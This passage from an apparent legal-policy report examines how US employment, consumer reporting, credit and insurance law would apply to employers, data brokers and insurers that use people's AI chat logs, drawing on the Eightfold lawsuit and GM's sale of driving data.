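### Limits in the United States

American employees have much less protection, partly because most of them work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. If the warehouse read Marta's CV on the company's account and dismissed her for planning to leave, it probably wouldn't be breaking the law in most states.

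The Stored Communications Act, which makes it hard to subpoena chats from a provider, also forbids unauthorized access to stored communications. Employers usually satisfy it through consent, because staff accept a policy that lets the company monitor its systems. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, but notice doesn't limit what they may read.

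The act gives more protection to personal accounts. In 2008 a federal court in New York held that a fitness company had violated it by using a former employee's saved password to read his Hotmail. An employer that opened Marta's own ChatGPT account because her browser had remembered the password would have the same problem.

Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over pay or conditions, with or without a union. If Marta used the work assistant to draft a petition for her colleagues to sign about lifting equipment, the warehouse couldn't lawfully punish her for it, and searching the logs for signs of organizing could itself be illegal. A purely personal complaint is less likely to be protected, because the law covers group action.

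The Americans with Disabilities Act lets an employer make medical inquiries of current staff only if they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Searching chat logs for the names of antidepressants looks very much like a medical inquiry, while coming across Marta's back pain during a data leak investigation looks much less like one. Even then, the warehouse couldn't lawfully dismiss her because of a disability if she could do the job with reasonable accommodations, but she would have to prove that the disability was the reason for her dismissal.

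### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

California has now gone further than federal law, though not very far on chats. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that would have restricted automated discipline and dismissal. Newsom shared McNerney's concerns but considered the rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). McNerney returned with SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had tied their support for Newsom's expected presidential bid to a package of nine AI bills, and got seven of them.

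SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must notify the employee in writing and describe the employee's own data on request. The penalty is $500 per violation.

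An AI model that read the warehouse's chat logs and scored staff for disloyalty would count as an automated decision system. If the warehouse dismissed Marta mainly because of her score, she would at least learn that it had used her chats. But a manager could corroborate the score with the same data that produced it, for example by reading the chat about her CV and accepting the score.

The law has a bigger gap when managers read the chat logs themselves, because they aren't using an automated decision system. Its definition covers systems that issue a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and excludes databases and other compilations of data. The requirement for human review also covers only discipline and dismissal, so it wouldn't apply to a promotion scheme like Accenture's.

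An earlier version of the law would have helped Marta more. *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a ban on systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do, which would have covered software that flags people likely to leave. The final law only bars employers from predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them for it. It separately bars employers from using these systems to infer protected characteristics such as disability.

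A companion law, AB 1883, may matter more for chat logs. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use AI surveillance tools to recognize or predict an individual's emotional state, and the law's definition of those tools includes ones that collect communications. Software that searched work chats for anger or burnout would therefore seem to be illegal, even if nobody lost their job over it. An employer might argue that it was looking for people at risk of self-harm, since the law doesn't prohibit using surveillance tools to ensure safety. The EU's AI Act also bans emotion recognition at work, but the European Commission reads that ban as covering biometric data such as faces and voices, not text.

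*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center as saying there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring by employers. That overlooks the federal limits, but it fairly describes the position of an employee whose manager simply reads the log.

### Asking applicants for their chats

Employers increasingly want to know how well candidates work with AI, and prompts are good evidence of that. The design company Canva announced in 2025 that it expected candidates for some engineering jobs to use AI assistants during technical interviews. The interviewer sees prompts that the candidate wrote for the interview. This seems unobjectionable, and it is probably a better test than asking candidates to describe their skills.

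Asking for a candidate's own chat history would be very different from reading chats on a work account, because the employer would see the candidate's questions about health as well as coding. The closest American precedent is the dispute over social media passwords. In 2012, after its prison service asked an officer for his Facebook password, Maryland became the first state to ban employers from demanding such passwords. About half the states now have similar laws.

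Whether these laws cover an AI assistant depends on their definitions. California's social media law defines social media to include "online services or accounts", and it stops employers from asking applicants for an account's content as well as its password. Michigan's law protects personal internet accounts in general. Both would probably cover a consumer account with ChatGPT or Claude. State laws that cover only social networking might not cover an assistant, because a private chat isn't shared with other users.

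These laws generally don't protect accounts that the employer provides, so they wouldn't help Marta with the warehouse's account. They also don't stop applicants from volunteering their chats. A candidate might attach a long conversation to show how they solved a problem, forgetting that they mentioned their migraines in it. Under the disabilities act, an employer can't ask about a candidate's health before making a job offer, but it can read what the candidate sends.

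## Eightfold and the US law on reports about people

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is the main federal law on the information behind hiring, lending and insurance decisions. It mostly regulates companies that assemble or evaluate information about people and sell it to those who decide on their loans, insurance policies and jobs. The Act calls such a company, such as a credit bureau, a consumer reporting agency, and it calls what the company supplies a consumer report. An employer that reads chats on its own account, or gets them from a candidate, doesn't need an outside supplier.

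In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores candidates for large employers, arguing that the company is also a consumer reporting agency. They complain about its use of résumés, online profiles and tracking data, not conversations with AI assistants. But a company that turned Marta's chats into a score for lenders would raise much the same question.

### What the applicants allege

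Erin Kistler, one of the two plaintiffs suing Eightfold, has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for product manager jobs at PayPal through web pages with Eightfold's name in their addresses, and got no interview. The other plaintiff, Sruti Bhaumik, has managed projects for more than ten years. Eightfold has over 100 customers, and Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) names Bayer, Chevron and Microsoft among them.

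The complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) describes how Eightfold produces its "Match Score", which runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. A language model first compares the candidate's résumé with the job description, looking for similar skills even where the titles differ. The software then calculates other features, such as how closely the candidate's past employers resemble the new one, how likely the candidate is to accept, and how closely they match the hiring manager and the company's best performers. It combines these into a prediction, using tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. The employer sees a ranked list, and the plaintiffs say recruiters typically look only at the top of it.

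The evidence for what goes into the score is uneven. Eightfold's marketing describes analysing data from public sources such as LinkedIn, GitHub and Crunchbase, and its privacy policy mentions inferences about a candidate's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. The claim that Eightfold gathered Kistler's location, device activity and cookies is weaker, because her lawyers make it "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for something they expect to prove but don't yet know. *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (Kulp, 2026) reports that Eightfold disputes the claims.

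The plaintiffs argue that the score is a consumer report, so Eightfold and its customers should have told applicants about it, asked their permission and let them correct mistakes. They also sued under a similar California law. Eightfold moved the case from state to federal court and asked the judge in April to dismiss it. Searches up to early December 2026 found no ruling on the motion, and Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described the question as open on 1 October.

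### What counts as a consumer report

The *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018), the Federal Trade Commission's published copy of the statute, gives a definition with several parts, and information has to meet all of them.

First, there must be a communication of information, in any form. A bare number is enough, so a broker can't avoid the Act by keeping the conversations and selling only a score derived from them.

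The information must also bear on a person's creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. Almost any chat log would qualify. Congress used broad terms because it was worried about wide-ranging files. Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored the Act, told the Senate about a company with dossiers on 45 million people. They covered drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, and much of the information came from conversations with neighbours. People now tell AI assistants many of the same things themselves.

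The information must also be used, expected to be used, or collected as a factor in deciding whether a person is eligible for personal credit or insurance, employment, or a few other things the Act lists. It doesn't have to settle the decision, so the fact that recruiters make the final choice doesn't put Eightfold outside the Act.

The information must come from a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative, to supply consumer reports to third parties. The definition is circular, since a report must come from an agency and an agency is a business that supplies reports. Credit bureaus can meet it, and so can companies that sell driving reports to car insurers. Most of the argument about Eightfold concerns this requirement. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that a tool that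 only organizes job titles and dates is less likely to produce consumer reports than one that makes subjective assessments of candidates, such as their "hireability".

Even information that passes these tests may be excluded. The most important exclusion covers a report that contains only information about the company's own transactions or experiences with the person. For example, a shop can tell another shop that a customer paid late without becoming a credit bureau.

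### Eightfold's reply

According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues in its motion that the Act doesn't apply to software that analyses information applicants provide, when employers use the results internally. It describes itself as a software maker whose product employers build into their own personnel systems.

Polenberg (2026), a trial lawyer who represents businesses, develops this view in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. Polenberg points out that a company selling database software doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it, and that the developer of an AI tool doesn't choose whom to assess, start the assessment or control what the employer does with the result. Polenberg wants courts to ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to whom,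 and who controlled the system. If the employer ran the tool on its own files, it is hard to see who supplied the employer with a report.

This is a good argument for some hiring software, but it doesn't quite fit what the plaintiffs describe. A credit bureau doesn't choose its subjects either, since a computer produces the report when a lender asks for it. The database comparison also depends on the customer supplying the data, but Eightfold allegedly adds information from public sources and from its own records of other applicants.

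Eightfold does have a helpful precedent from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the judge in its case. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a couple who had once sold a home for less than they owed on it were trying to refinance their next one. Lenders checked them with software licensed from Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Three of the eight reports it produced wrongly showed a foreclosure. A jury awarded the couple $30,000, but the appeals court reversed the judgment by two votes to one. It held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it intends to supply consumer reports, and that Fannie Mae intended only to tell lenders which loans it would buy.

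The ruling gives Eightfold its argument about intention, but two of the court's reasons seem to weaken its case. Fannie Mae was telling lenders about its own future purchases, whereas Eightfold isn't hiring anyone it scores, and employers pay for its prediction about the candidate. The court also stressed that Fannie Mae's software used only information from lenders and credit bureaus and added no new evaluation of the borrower.

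National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) also identifies a second defence, the exclusion for a firm's own dealings. It worked for LinkedIn, which sold employers a tool for finding people who had worked with a candidate. Tracee Sweet lost a job offer after the employer checked references it may have found through the tool. In *Sweet v. LinkedIn Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2015), a magistrate judge dismissed the claim, holding that members had given LinkedIn their work histories to publish. According to the law firm Mintz (2015), the judge also thought that employers used the tool to find people to ask about a candidate, not to make the decision, and allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

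Eightfold can similarly say that applicants typed their details into its pages. But the exclusion covers only reports based solely on the firm's own dealings, so Eightfold would lose it by using even one outside source. A ranked score is also much closer to a hiring decision than a list of former colleagues is.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to accept the alleged facts as true, so a dispute over what Eightfold's software collects will probably have to wait. The federal claim therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving this stage, though winning it would be harder.

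The plaintiffs also cite *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-06* (2024), in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that the Act often governs scores that employers buy from third parties. The bureau reasoned that a developer could be assembling or evaluating information if it drew on sources other than the employer receiving the score. The bureau rescinded the circular in 2025, according to the technology careers site Built In. This removed a useful interpretation but didn't change the statute.

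The federal Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation without proof of loss, but only for wilful violations. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that a company doesn't violate the Act wilfully if it followed a reasonable reading of unclear text, which should help Eightfold. California's law allows $10,000, or the person's actual losses if greater, so the state claim may be the bigger risk for the company.

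### What an agency and its customers have to do

If the Act applies, duties fall on both the company that makes the report and the one that uses it.

| Duty | Who has it | What it would mean for a report built from chats |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible purpose | Agency and user | The agency may supply the report only for purposes the Act lists, such as a loan application, insurance underwriting or hiring |
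| Accuracy | Agency | It needs reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", including about whose debts or illness a chat describes |
| Access | Agency | Marta can ask for the information held on her and where it came from |
| Dispute | Agency | It has to investigate her objection, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete what is wrong or can't be verified |
| Old information | Agency | It has to leave out most unfavourable items more than seven years old |
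| Written authorization | Employer | It must tell the candidate in a separate document, and get written permission, before obtaining the report |
| Notice before rejection | Employer | It must give the candidate a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before acting on it |
| Adverse action notice | Lender, insurer or employer | It must tell the person that a report counted against them, name the agency and explain how to get a free copy and dispute it |

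The agency must also have the employer certify that it will follow the employment rules. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* lists Eightfold's alleged failure to get these certifications among the claims against the company.

An adverse action is a refusal, a worse price or another unfavourable decision. In insurance, it includes cancelling a policy or reducing cover. In employment, it includes any decision that harms a current or prospective employee, so a missed promotion can count. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling, an insurer also owes notice to first-time customers if the report made their opening quote higher than it would otherwise have been.

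These duties would be very useful to Marta, who at present would have no way to learn that a chat had counted against her. Whether they would apply in her case depends on who made the report and why, as three invented products show.

### A broker's "financial stress" score

Suppose a data broker buys chats that a browser extension copied, works out who wrote them, and sells lenders a "financial stress" score from 1 to 100 for each person. Marta, who had asked a chatbot which of two overdue credit cards to pay first, scores 81.

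The Act covers this product because the score concerns Marta's credit capacity, the broker produces such scores for a fee, and lenders buy them to decide on applications. The exclusion for a firm's own dealings doesn't apply because Marta never dealt with the broker. A contract term declaring that the score isn't a consumer report wouldn't help if the broker knew what lenders did with it.

Suppose the score is based partly on a chat in which Marta helped a friend write to a debt collector. If she disputes this item, the broker has to investigate. A credit bureau can ask the bank that reported a debt to check its records, but no bank has a record of whose debt Marta was asking about. The broker has to delete any item it can't verify. A broker that followed this rule might lose much of its data to disputes, which could make the score unprofitable even though the Act doesn't ban it.

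The broker could protect itself better by selling lenders only what it had learned from a paid panel's chats, such as which shopping habits go with money worries. A lender that applied such a finding to its own customers' card purchases would be using its own data, and the broker would have supplied no report about Marta. If the broker calculated the score from her purchases, the Act would apply, but her file would contain her purchases and not the panel's chats that had made them look suspicious.

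### A provider that lends to its own users

If an AI provider started a loan business and set each user's interest rate partly from their chats, it would have far more detailed information than the broker, but the Act would hardly apply to it. No provider is known to do this.

A business is an agency only if it supplies reports to third parties. A provider that uses its own chat logs to set rates on its own loans does not meet this requirement, so Marta would have no right under the Act to see the file, dispute it or be told that a chat had raised her rate.

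The exclusion for a firm's own transactions matters once the provider shares information about a user. Suppose it tells a partner bank that Marta has asked about missed payments six times this year. The provider would argue that this is its own experience with its own user, and she did ask it six times. But she owes the money to two card companies, and the provider knows about those debts only because she mentioned them.

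In a 1998 letter about a bank that wanted to share information from customers' loan applications, FTC staff concluded that what customers had written about their dealings with other companies was not the bank's own transaction or experience. The judge in *Sweet* didn't think the letter decided the LinkedIn case, but LinkedIn's members had supplied their histories for publication, whereas Marta asked a private question. The staff's reading looks better for chats, because otherwise a company could remove almost any fact from the Act's protection by persuading people to type it in. The law is still doubtful, though, because no court is known to have applied the exclusion to conversations with an assistant.

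The provider could also lose the exclusion by adding other data. For example, if OpenAI gave a bank a report that combined chats with the purchase data it receives from advertisers, the report would no longer be limited to OpenAI's own dealings with the user.

Companies under common ownership can share more with each other. They may freely share their own experiences with a person, and may share other information about that person if they first clearly disclose this and offer an opt-out. A provider could therefore put its loan business in a sister company and send it a great deal of information. The main limit is that these exclusions generally don't cover medical information sent to an affiliate. The Act's definition of medical information includes health information that comes from the consumer, so Marta's note about her back would count even if she had never seen a doctor.

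Strangely, Marta would have more rights against a broker with a few of her stolen prompts than against the company that holds all of them. The exclusion makes sense for a shop that records which customers paid late, because it has little other information about them, but less sense for a company whose "experience" with a customer includes three years of questions about her health, marriage and money.

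### A marketing dataset that an insurer reuses

In the last example, a research firm sells brands access to a searchable collection of chats, each with a hashed email address. The firm's contract forbids any use in insurance. An insurer's marketing department subscribes. Later, the insurer's pricing team hashes its policyholders' email addresses, finds the matches, and raises premiums for people who have discussed their drinking.

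Read literally, the Act might cover the dataset, because somebody has used it in underwriting. The difficulty is again the seller's intention. A Thomson Reuters search service wrongly linked James Kidd to a theft conviction, and he lost the chance of a job with Georgia's public health department. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, rejected his claim because the company had not intended its service for such decisions, had forbidden customers to use it that way, and had taken steps to enforce the ban. The Ninth Circuit relied on *Kidd* in the Fannie Mae case.

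If the research firm was equally careful, it probably isn't a consumer reporting agency, so the chats aren't consumer reports. The insurer then owes Marta no notice under the Act, even though it broke the contract. State insurance law might restrict what the insurer did, but Marta would first have to find out about it. This is the most worrying of the three products, because the insurer avoids the Act by hiding its plans from the seller.

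The result could change if the seller knew, or had plainly stopped checking. In 2012 Spokeo, a website that combines public records, social media and other sources into profiles of people, paid $800,000 to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC alleged that Spokeo had marketed its profiles to recruiters and personnel departments between 2008 and 2010. The profiles could include a person's hobbies, ethnicity, religion and economic health. In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms to forbid such uses and to deny being a consumer reporting agency, but the FTC alleged that it did nothing to make sure existing customers complied.

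The commission described this as its first case over the sale of internet and social media data for employment screening. The case is the closest historical parallel to a market in chats, though a settlement doesn't bind later courts. If an insurer's pricing team logged in every day, a seller like the research firm would be wise to investigate rather than rely on a clause that nobody enforced.

### What a careful agency could still sell

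The Act mostly sets conditions on reports rather than banning them. Suppose an agency obtained Marta's chats with her permission, confirmed that she wrote them and that the debts were hers, left out anything about her health, and supplied a report only when she applied for credit. The agency could report that she was behind on two credit cards and had asked how to skip a payment. The lender could refuse her if it sent her the notice. She could dispute an error, but she couldn't object that the information was private.

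Congress wanted people to know what others were using against them. The Senate report on the bill explained that a person who doesn't know why they were rejected can't "tell his side of the story". Knowing the reason helps particularly with mistakes like the one described earlier, in which a nurse's questions about patients look like questions about herself, but it doesn't help someone whose chats are accurate and embarrassing.

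The Act's permission requirement also protects candidates less than it seems to. An employer needs a candidate's written authorization before it obtains a consumer report, and the plaintiffs in *Kistler* infer a right to refuse. But the Act doesn't require an employer to keep considering someone who refuses. An agency that asked for chats in a routine background check could probably get many people to sign because they needed the job.

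Health information has stronger protection. An agency generally needs a person's consent to include medical information in a report for insurance. For credit or employment, the consent must be specific and written, and the information must be relevant. A separate rule bars lenders from obtaining or using medical information to decide whether someone is eligible for credit, with exceptions that regulators set. This is close to a use ban, because it applies whether the information came from an agency, an app or Marta herself. One exception lets a lender consider medical debt, as long as it treats the debt no worse than other debts and ignores the illness behind it. A lender could therefore consider an unpaid hospital bill that Marta mentioned in her chat, but not her back injury.

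### Credit discrimination law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 applies to lenders wherever their information comes from, so it would cover the provider that lends to its own users. It forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because someone receives public assistance or has exercised their consumer credit rights. A lender that raised Marta's rate because a chat showed she was divorced or on benefits would break the law. The list doesn't include being behind on two cards or looking for another job. It also omits disability, which makes the rule on medical information more important.

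The regulation under this act also bars lenders from asking applicants about certain subjects, such as birth control or plans to have children. A lender that requested a whole chat log could easily receive this information anyway, and would then find it hard to prove that the information had made no difference. A cautious lender therefore has a good reason not to ask for chats at all.

A score can also discriminate without containing any of these facts. A credit model trained on chats could pick up gender patterns, as the language model in Zaman and Garimella's tests did, and give women worse rates because of how they write. If nobody intended this, its legality depends on the doctrine of disparate impact, which holds a company responsible for unjustified discriminatory results.

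Federal support for the disparate impact doctrine has weakened. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove it from the credit regulation. According to Mills, the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 memorandum that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment conflict with civil rights law, and 14 state attorneys general replied in September that they would keep enforcing the doctrine. An applicant's protection against a biased score may therefore increasingly depend on where they live.

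The credit discrimination act also gives applicants who are refused credit a right to the specific reasons. A lender normally has 30 days to act on a completed application, and it can't just tell the applicant that they failed to reach its minimum score. If the real reason was a chat about skipping a payment, a truthful lender would have to give a reason that reflected that chat.

But this right mainly helps people who are refused. If the provider in the second example offers Marta a more expensive loan and she accepts it, the credit discrimination act doesn't generally entitle her to reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does require a notice when a lender gives someone materially worse terms because of a consumer report, but the provider's own chat logs aren't a consumer report. The provider could charge her more for years because of one conversation without telling her.

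### The broker rule that the government withdrew

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule that would have closed much of the gap in the third example. Information a company sold would have counted as a consumer report if a buyer used it to decide on credit, insurance or employment, even if the seller did not expect that use. Brokers that sold certain financial information, including people's debt payments, income tier and credit history, would generally have counted as consumer reporting agencies however their customers used it.

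The rule would probably have covered a dataset drawn from chats that showed Marta was behind on her credit card payments, even if the seller offered it only to advertisers. Whether it covered her questions about drinking or back pain would have depended on what the buyer did with them. The rule wouldn't have changed the second example much, since a provider that uses its own logs isn't selling anything.

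Industry groups objected that the proposal stretched the Act and would interfere with fraud checks that rely on the same data. The rule might well have lost in court. Two appeals courts had already held that a company must intend to supply consumer reports to count as a consumer reporting agency, and since 2024 federal courts no longer have to defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The bureau, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying that such rulemaking was not necessary or appropriate at that time.

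The National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit that works for low-income consumers, has since promoted state laws as an alternative. State legislatures can write their own definitions, so they needn't follow the federal courts' reading of "purpose". Their laws would protect only some Americans, though, and companies could challenge them. The federal Act leaves states free to regulate consumer reporting except on a list of subjects. In October 2025 the bureau argued that this list displaces state law broadly, reversing its 2022 position. Courts don't have to accept that view, but a data broker challenging a new state law could cite it.

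## Driving data sold to car insurers

General Motors (GM) recorded how millions of Americans drove and sold the records to two companies that supplied reports to insurers. Insurers used the data to price policies, and many drivers did not know. No insurer is known to have priced a policy on chats with an AI assistant, but the GM case is the clearest precedent for what could happen to Marta's chats, because regulators traced the data from the sign-up screen to the premium. GM settled the federal case without admitting or denying the allegations, so many of the details come from the regulators' account.

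### From the dealership to the premium

GM's OnStar service connects a car to a remote network and can summon help after a crash. The FTC's *Complaint* describes the three screens on which buyers usually enrolled at the dealership. The first presented OnStar's terms for buyers to accept, and anyone who tried to decline saw a warning that this would switch off all services, including the automatic crash response. The second had one "accept" button for both alerts, such as those about tyre pressure, and an unrelated feature called Smart Driver, which recorded how the person drove. The third summarized the buyer's choices and listed the alerts but not Smart Driver, so Smart Driver was also missing from any printout the buyer took home.

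GM presented Smart Driver as a kind of game, with badges and "streaks" for good driving. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that dealership employees allegedly received bonuses for enrolling customers. Michigan's attorney general said that in many cases employees accepted the terms for customers without the customers' knowledge, according to *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data* (Walford, 2026). The states also allege that GM, through its app, wrongly told more than 370,000 enrolled drivers that they weren't enrolled.

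Reading GM's privacy policy would not have alerted drivers to the sales. The California Attorney General's Office's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) paraphrases the policy as saying that GM did not sell any driving or location data and would disclose it for insurance only at the customer's express direction. That promise about insurers is more specific than the AI providers' general promises not to sell data.

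Once a driver had enrolled, the car's software recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds over 80 miles per hour and seat-belt use. GM agreed to supply this data to Verisk in December 2016 and to LexisNexis Risk Solutions in August 2019. Both are data brokers that also act as consumer reporting agencies. With the data, GM sent them each driver's name, address and vehicle identification number.

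The two companies typically compiled six months of driving into a report. LexisNexis listed every event with its date and time. Insurers used the reports to refuse cover, cancel it or raise premiums, and many drivers learned of the reports only from the adverse action notice. One told GM's customer service, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

The New York Times made the practice widely known in March 2024 with the story of Kenn Dahl, whose premium had risen by 21% and whose LexisNexis file covered 640 trips. Another driver, Temeika Clay, had an 80% increase after GM shared 603 driving records, according to Volvoikar (2026). Car insurance premiums were rising for nearly everyone in those years, so the driving data may not account for all of either increase.

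Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that the states put the number of affected drivers at nearly 10.3 million. I found no published figure for how many of them paid more for insurance. GM reportedly made about $20 million from its sales to the two brokers, or roughly $2 per driver. An AI provider with hundreds of millions of users and high computing costs would be tempted to sell their data at $2 each, though it would risk subscription and advertising revenue worth much more.

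GM stopped sharing data with Verisk and LexisNexis on 20 March 2024, days after the Times story and more than seven years after the first contract. It closed Smart Driver that June. Drivers found out as soon as they did partly because the data went through consumer reporting agencies, so insurers that acted on the reports had to send notices. Marta might not get a notice if an insurer took her chats from its own app.

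From at least 2018, GM also collected the precise location of some cars every three seconds, eventually from about nine million cars, and licensed the data to Wejo, a British company. With GM's approval, Wejo licensed the data to others for purposes such as analysing outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops. The FTC found that one car's data were precise enough to show it circling a hospital's parking garage.

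### The orders, the settlements and the Texas suits

The FTC announced its case against GM in January 2025 and finalized the order, which carried no fine, a year later in a 2–0 vote. According to the FTC, the order lasts 20 years. For the first five, GM may not give consumer reporting agencies any location or driving-behaviour data, even if the driver agrees. After that, it may do so with the driver's consent.

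The consent rules apply for the full 20 years and are much stricter than the screens they replace. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires GM to explain, outside any privacy policy or terms of service, what data it collects, why, and who receives it. GM must get separate consent for each unrelated feature. It can't make the car work worse for people who refuse, unless the feature technically needs the data. With some exceptions, GM had 180 days to delete the data it already held.

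Two parts of the order would be worth copying in a rule about chats. The order covers data that GM derives from the original records, including anything an algorithm generates, so GM can't keep the trip records and sell a "risky driver" label instead. It also requires consent when GM uses the data itself, which a promise not to sell wouldn't cover. The order is weaker on data already sold. GM has to ask buyers to delete their copies and must stop supplying any buyer that doesn't confirm receiving the request, but the order doesn't bind the buyers.

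GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million in May 2026. On 29 October, it agreed to pay $220 million to 35 other states and the District of Columbia, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). Weiss's *General Motors sold Smart Drive data, will pay New York millions* (2026) puts New York's share at more than $12 million, for more than 700,000 enrolled drivers. Together the settlements come to more than eleven times what GM reportedly made from the two brokers, which should discourage other companies from doing the same. GM says that the latest agreement concerns a product it has already ended and reinforces steps it has taken on privacy.

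Texas brought its own suit against GM and OnStar on 13 August 2024, alleging that insurers had used driving data to raise premiums, drop customers and refuse cover, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Accuses GM, OnStar of Violating Drivers' Data Privacy* (2024). Texas says the practice affected 1.8 million Texans. As of late October 2026 the suit was continuing, and the state was seeking a jury trial and up to $10,000 per violation.

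In January 2025 Texas also sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary, Arity. The state alleges that Arity collected driving data from phones by paying the makers of mobile apps to include its tracking code. Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025) reports the state's estimate that the data covered more than 45 million people and trillions of miles. Allstate allegedly used the data in its own underwriting and sold them to other insurers. This case resembles the browser extensions that copied AI chats more closely than the GM case does, because the phone's owner had installed an app for some other purpose.

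That suit has stalled over where Texas may bring it. In April 2025 a trial judge ruled that neither Allstate Corporation nor the Arity company sued alongside it had enough connection with Texas to be sued there, as Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) reports. The ruling didn't settle whether the tracking was lawful. Appeal judges seemed split when they heard Arity's side of the dispute on 21 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). Searches up to early December found no decision on the appeal.

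Drivers' own lawsuits have had mixed results. In March 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed only part of a proposed class action against Allstate. In a Texas case over data that Toyota allegedly shared with the insurer Progressive, a judge ruled that links to Toyota's terms had created a binding agreement and sent the driver to private arbitration (Shrake, 2025, *EDTX Orders Driver Data Lawsuit Against Toyota, Progressive to Arbitration*). OpenAI's US terms also send most disputes to arbitration, so a user in Marta's position could face the same obstacle.

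### How chat logs differ from driving data

Driving data measure the activity that a car insurer covers. Someone who brakes hard every day is probably following too closely or looking away, and both cause crashes. Insurers can also check the records against large numbers of past claims. Chats are usually less directly related to claims. Marta's question about gardening, for example, doesn't show that she will ever be unable to work. But a life insurer would learn far more from a message about a new cancer diagnosis than a car insurer learns from one sharp stop. Still, there seems to be no published test of chats against later claims. In studies such as Zaman and Garimella's, researchers tried to infer people's traits, not to predict what they would cost an insurer.

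GM's records were easy to link to a policy because the insurer already had the same vehicle number. An AI provider could link a chat log to a person almost as easily from its account data, but a company that bought copied chats would find no match for most applicants. Even a correct match doesn't show who was driving or typing. A vehicle number identifies only the car, so a teenager's speeding can end up in a parent's report. Similarly, a mother's chat log can include her daughter's homework question.

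Driving data can be ambiguous. A hard stop may mean that the driver was careless or that a child ran into the road. GM's contracts counted any speed over 80 miles per hour as an event, although one Texas toll road has a limit of 85. Over several hundred trips, though, many of these chance differences even out, and the reason for a driver's behavior often doesn't change the risk. A nurse who drives home from work at three in the morning, for example, is still on the road at a dangerous hour.

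With chats, it is crucial to know why a person asked a question. Someone who asks how much drinking damages the liver may be writing a novel about an alcoholic detective. The novelist might ask forty such questions, and a model given all forty would become more confident in the false conclusion that the novelist drinks heavily. More data reduces random errors, but these errors would all favor that same conclusion.

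Data from phones have a similar weakness. The plaintiffs in the Illinois case say that Arity's software could not reliably detect whether a person was driving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Narrows Privacy Case Over Driver Data Collection* (2026). If so, a passenger in a fast taxi could look like a reckless driver.

GM's customers might have guessed that an insurer would want their driving data, since insurers have advertised discounts for monitored driving for years. They were still surprised, because GM had told them that the feature was for their own benefit. Marta has less reason to expect that asking an AI assistant about lifting crates could affect the price of her income-protection insurance two years later. Her consent when she opened the account would be a poor defence for that use, even if the terms covered it.

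### State insurance rules on outside data

US state insurance law usually requires that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Rates are unfairly discriminatory in this narrow sense only if people with the same expected claims pay different amounts. Where the insurer got its information doesn't matter under this rule. Suppose a broker sold car insurers a "fatigue score" computed from chats, and Marta scored badly because she had asked how to stay awake on the drive home from a night shift. The rule could well allow the score if it predicted crashes.

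California has something close to a use ban for car insurance. Under Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, insurers set rates from the driver's safety record, annual mileage, years of experience and a limited set of other factors adopted by the insurance commissioner. A fatigue score isn't among them, so an insurer couldn't use it even if it were accurate and Marta had agreed.

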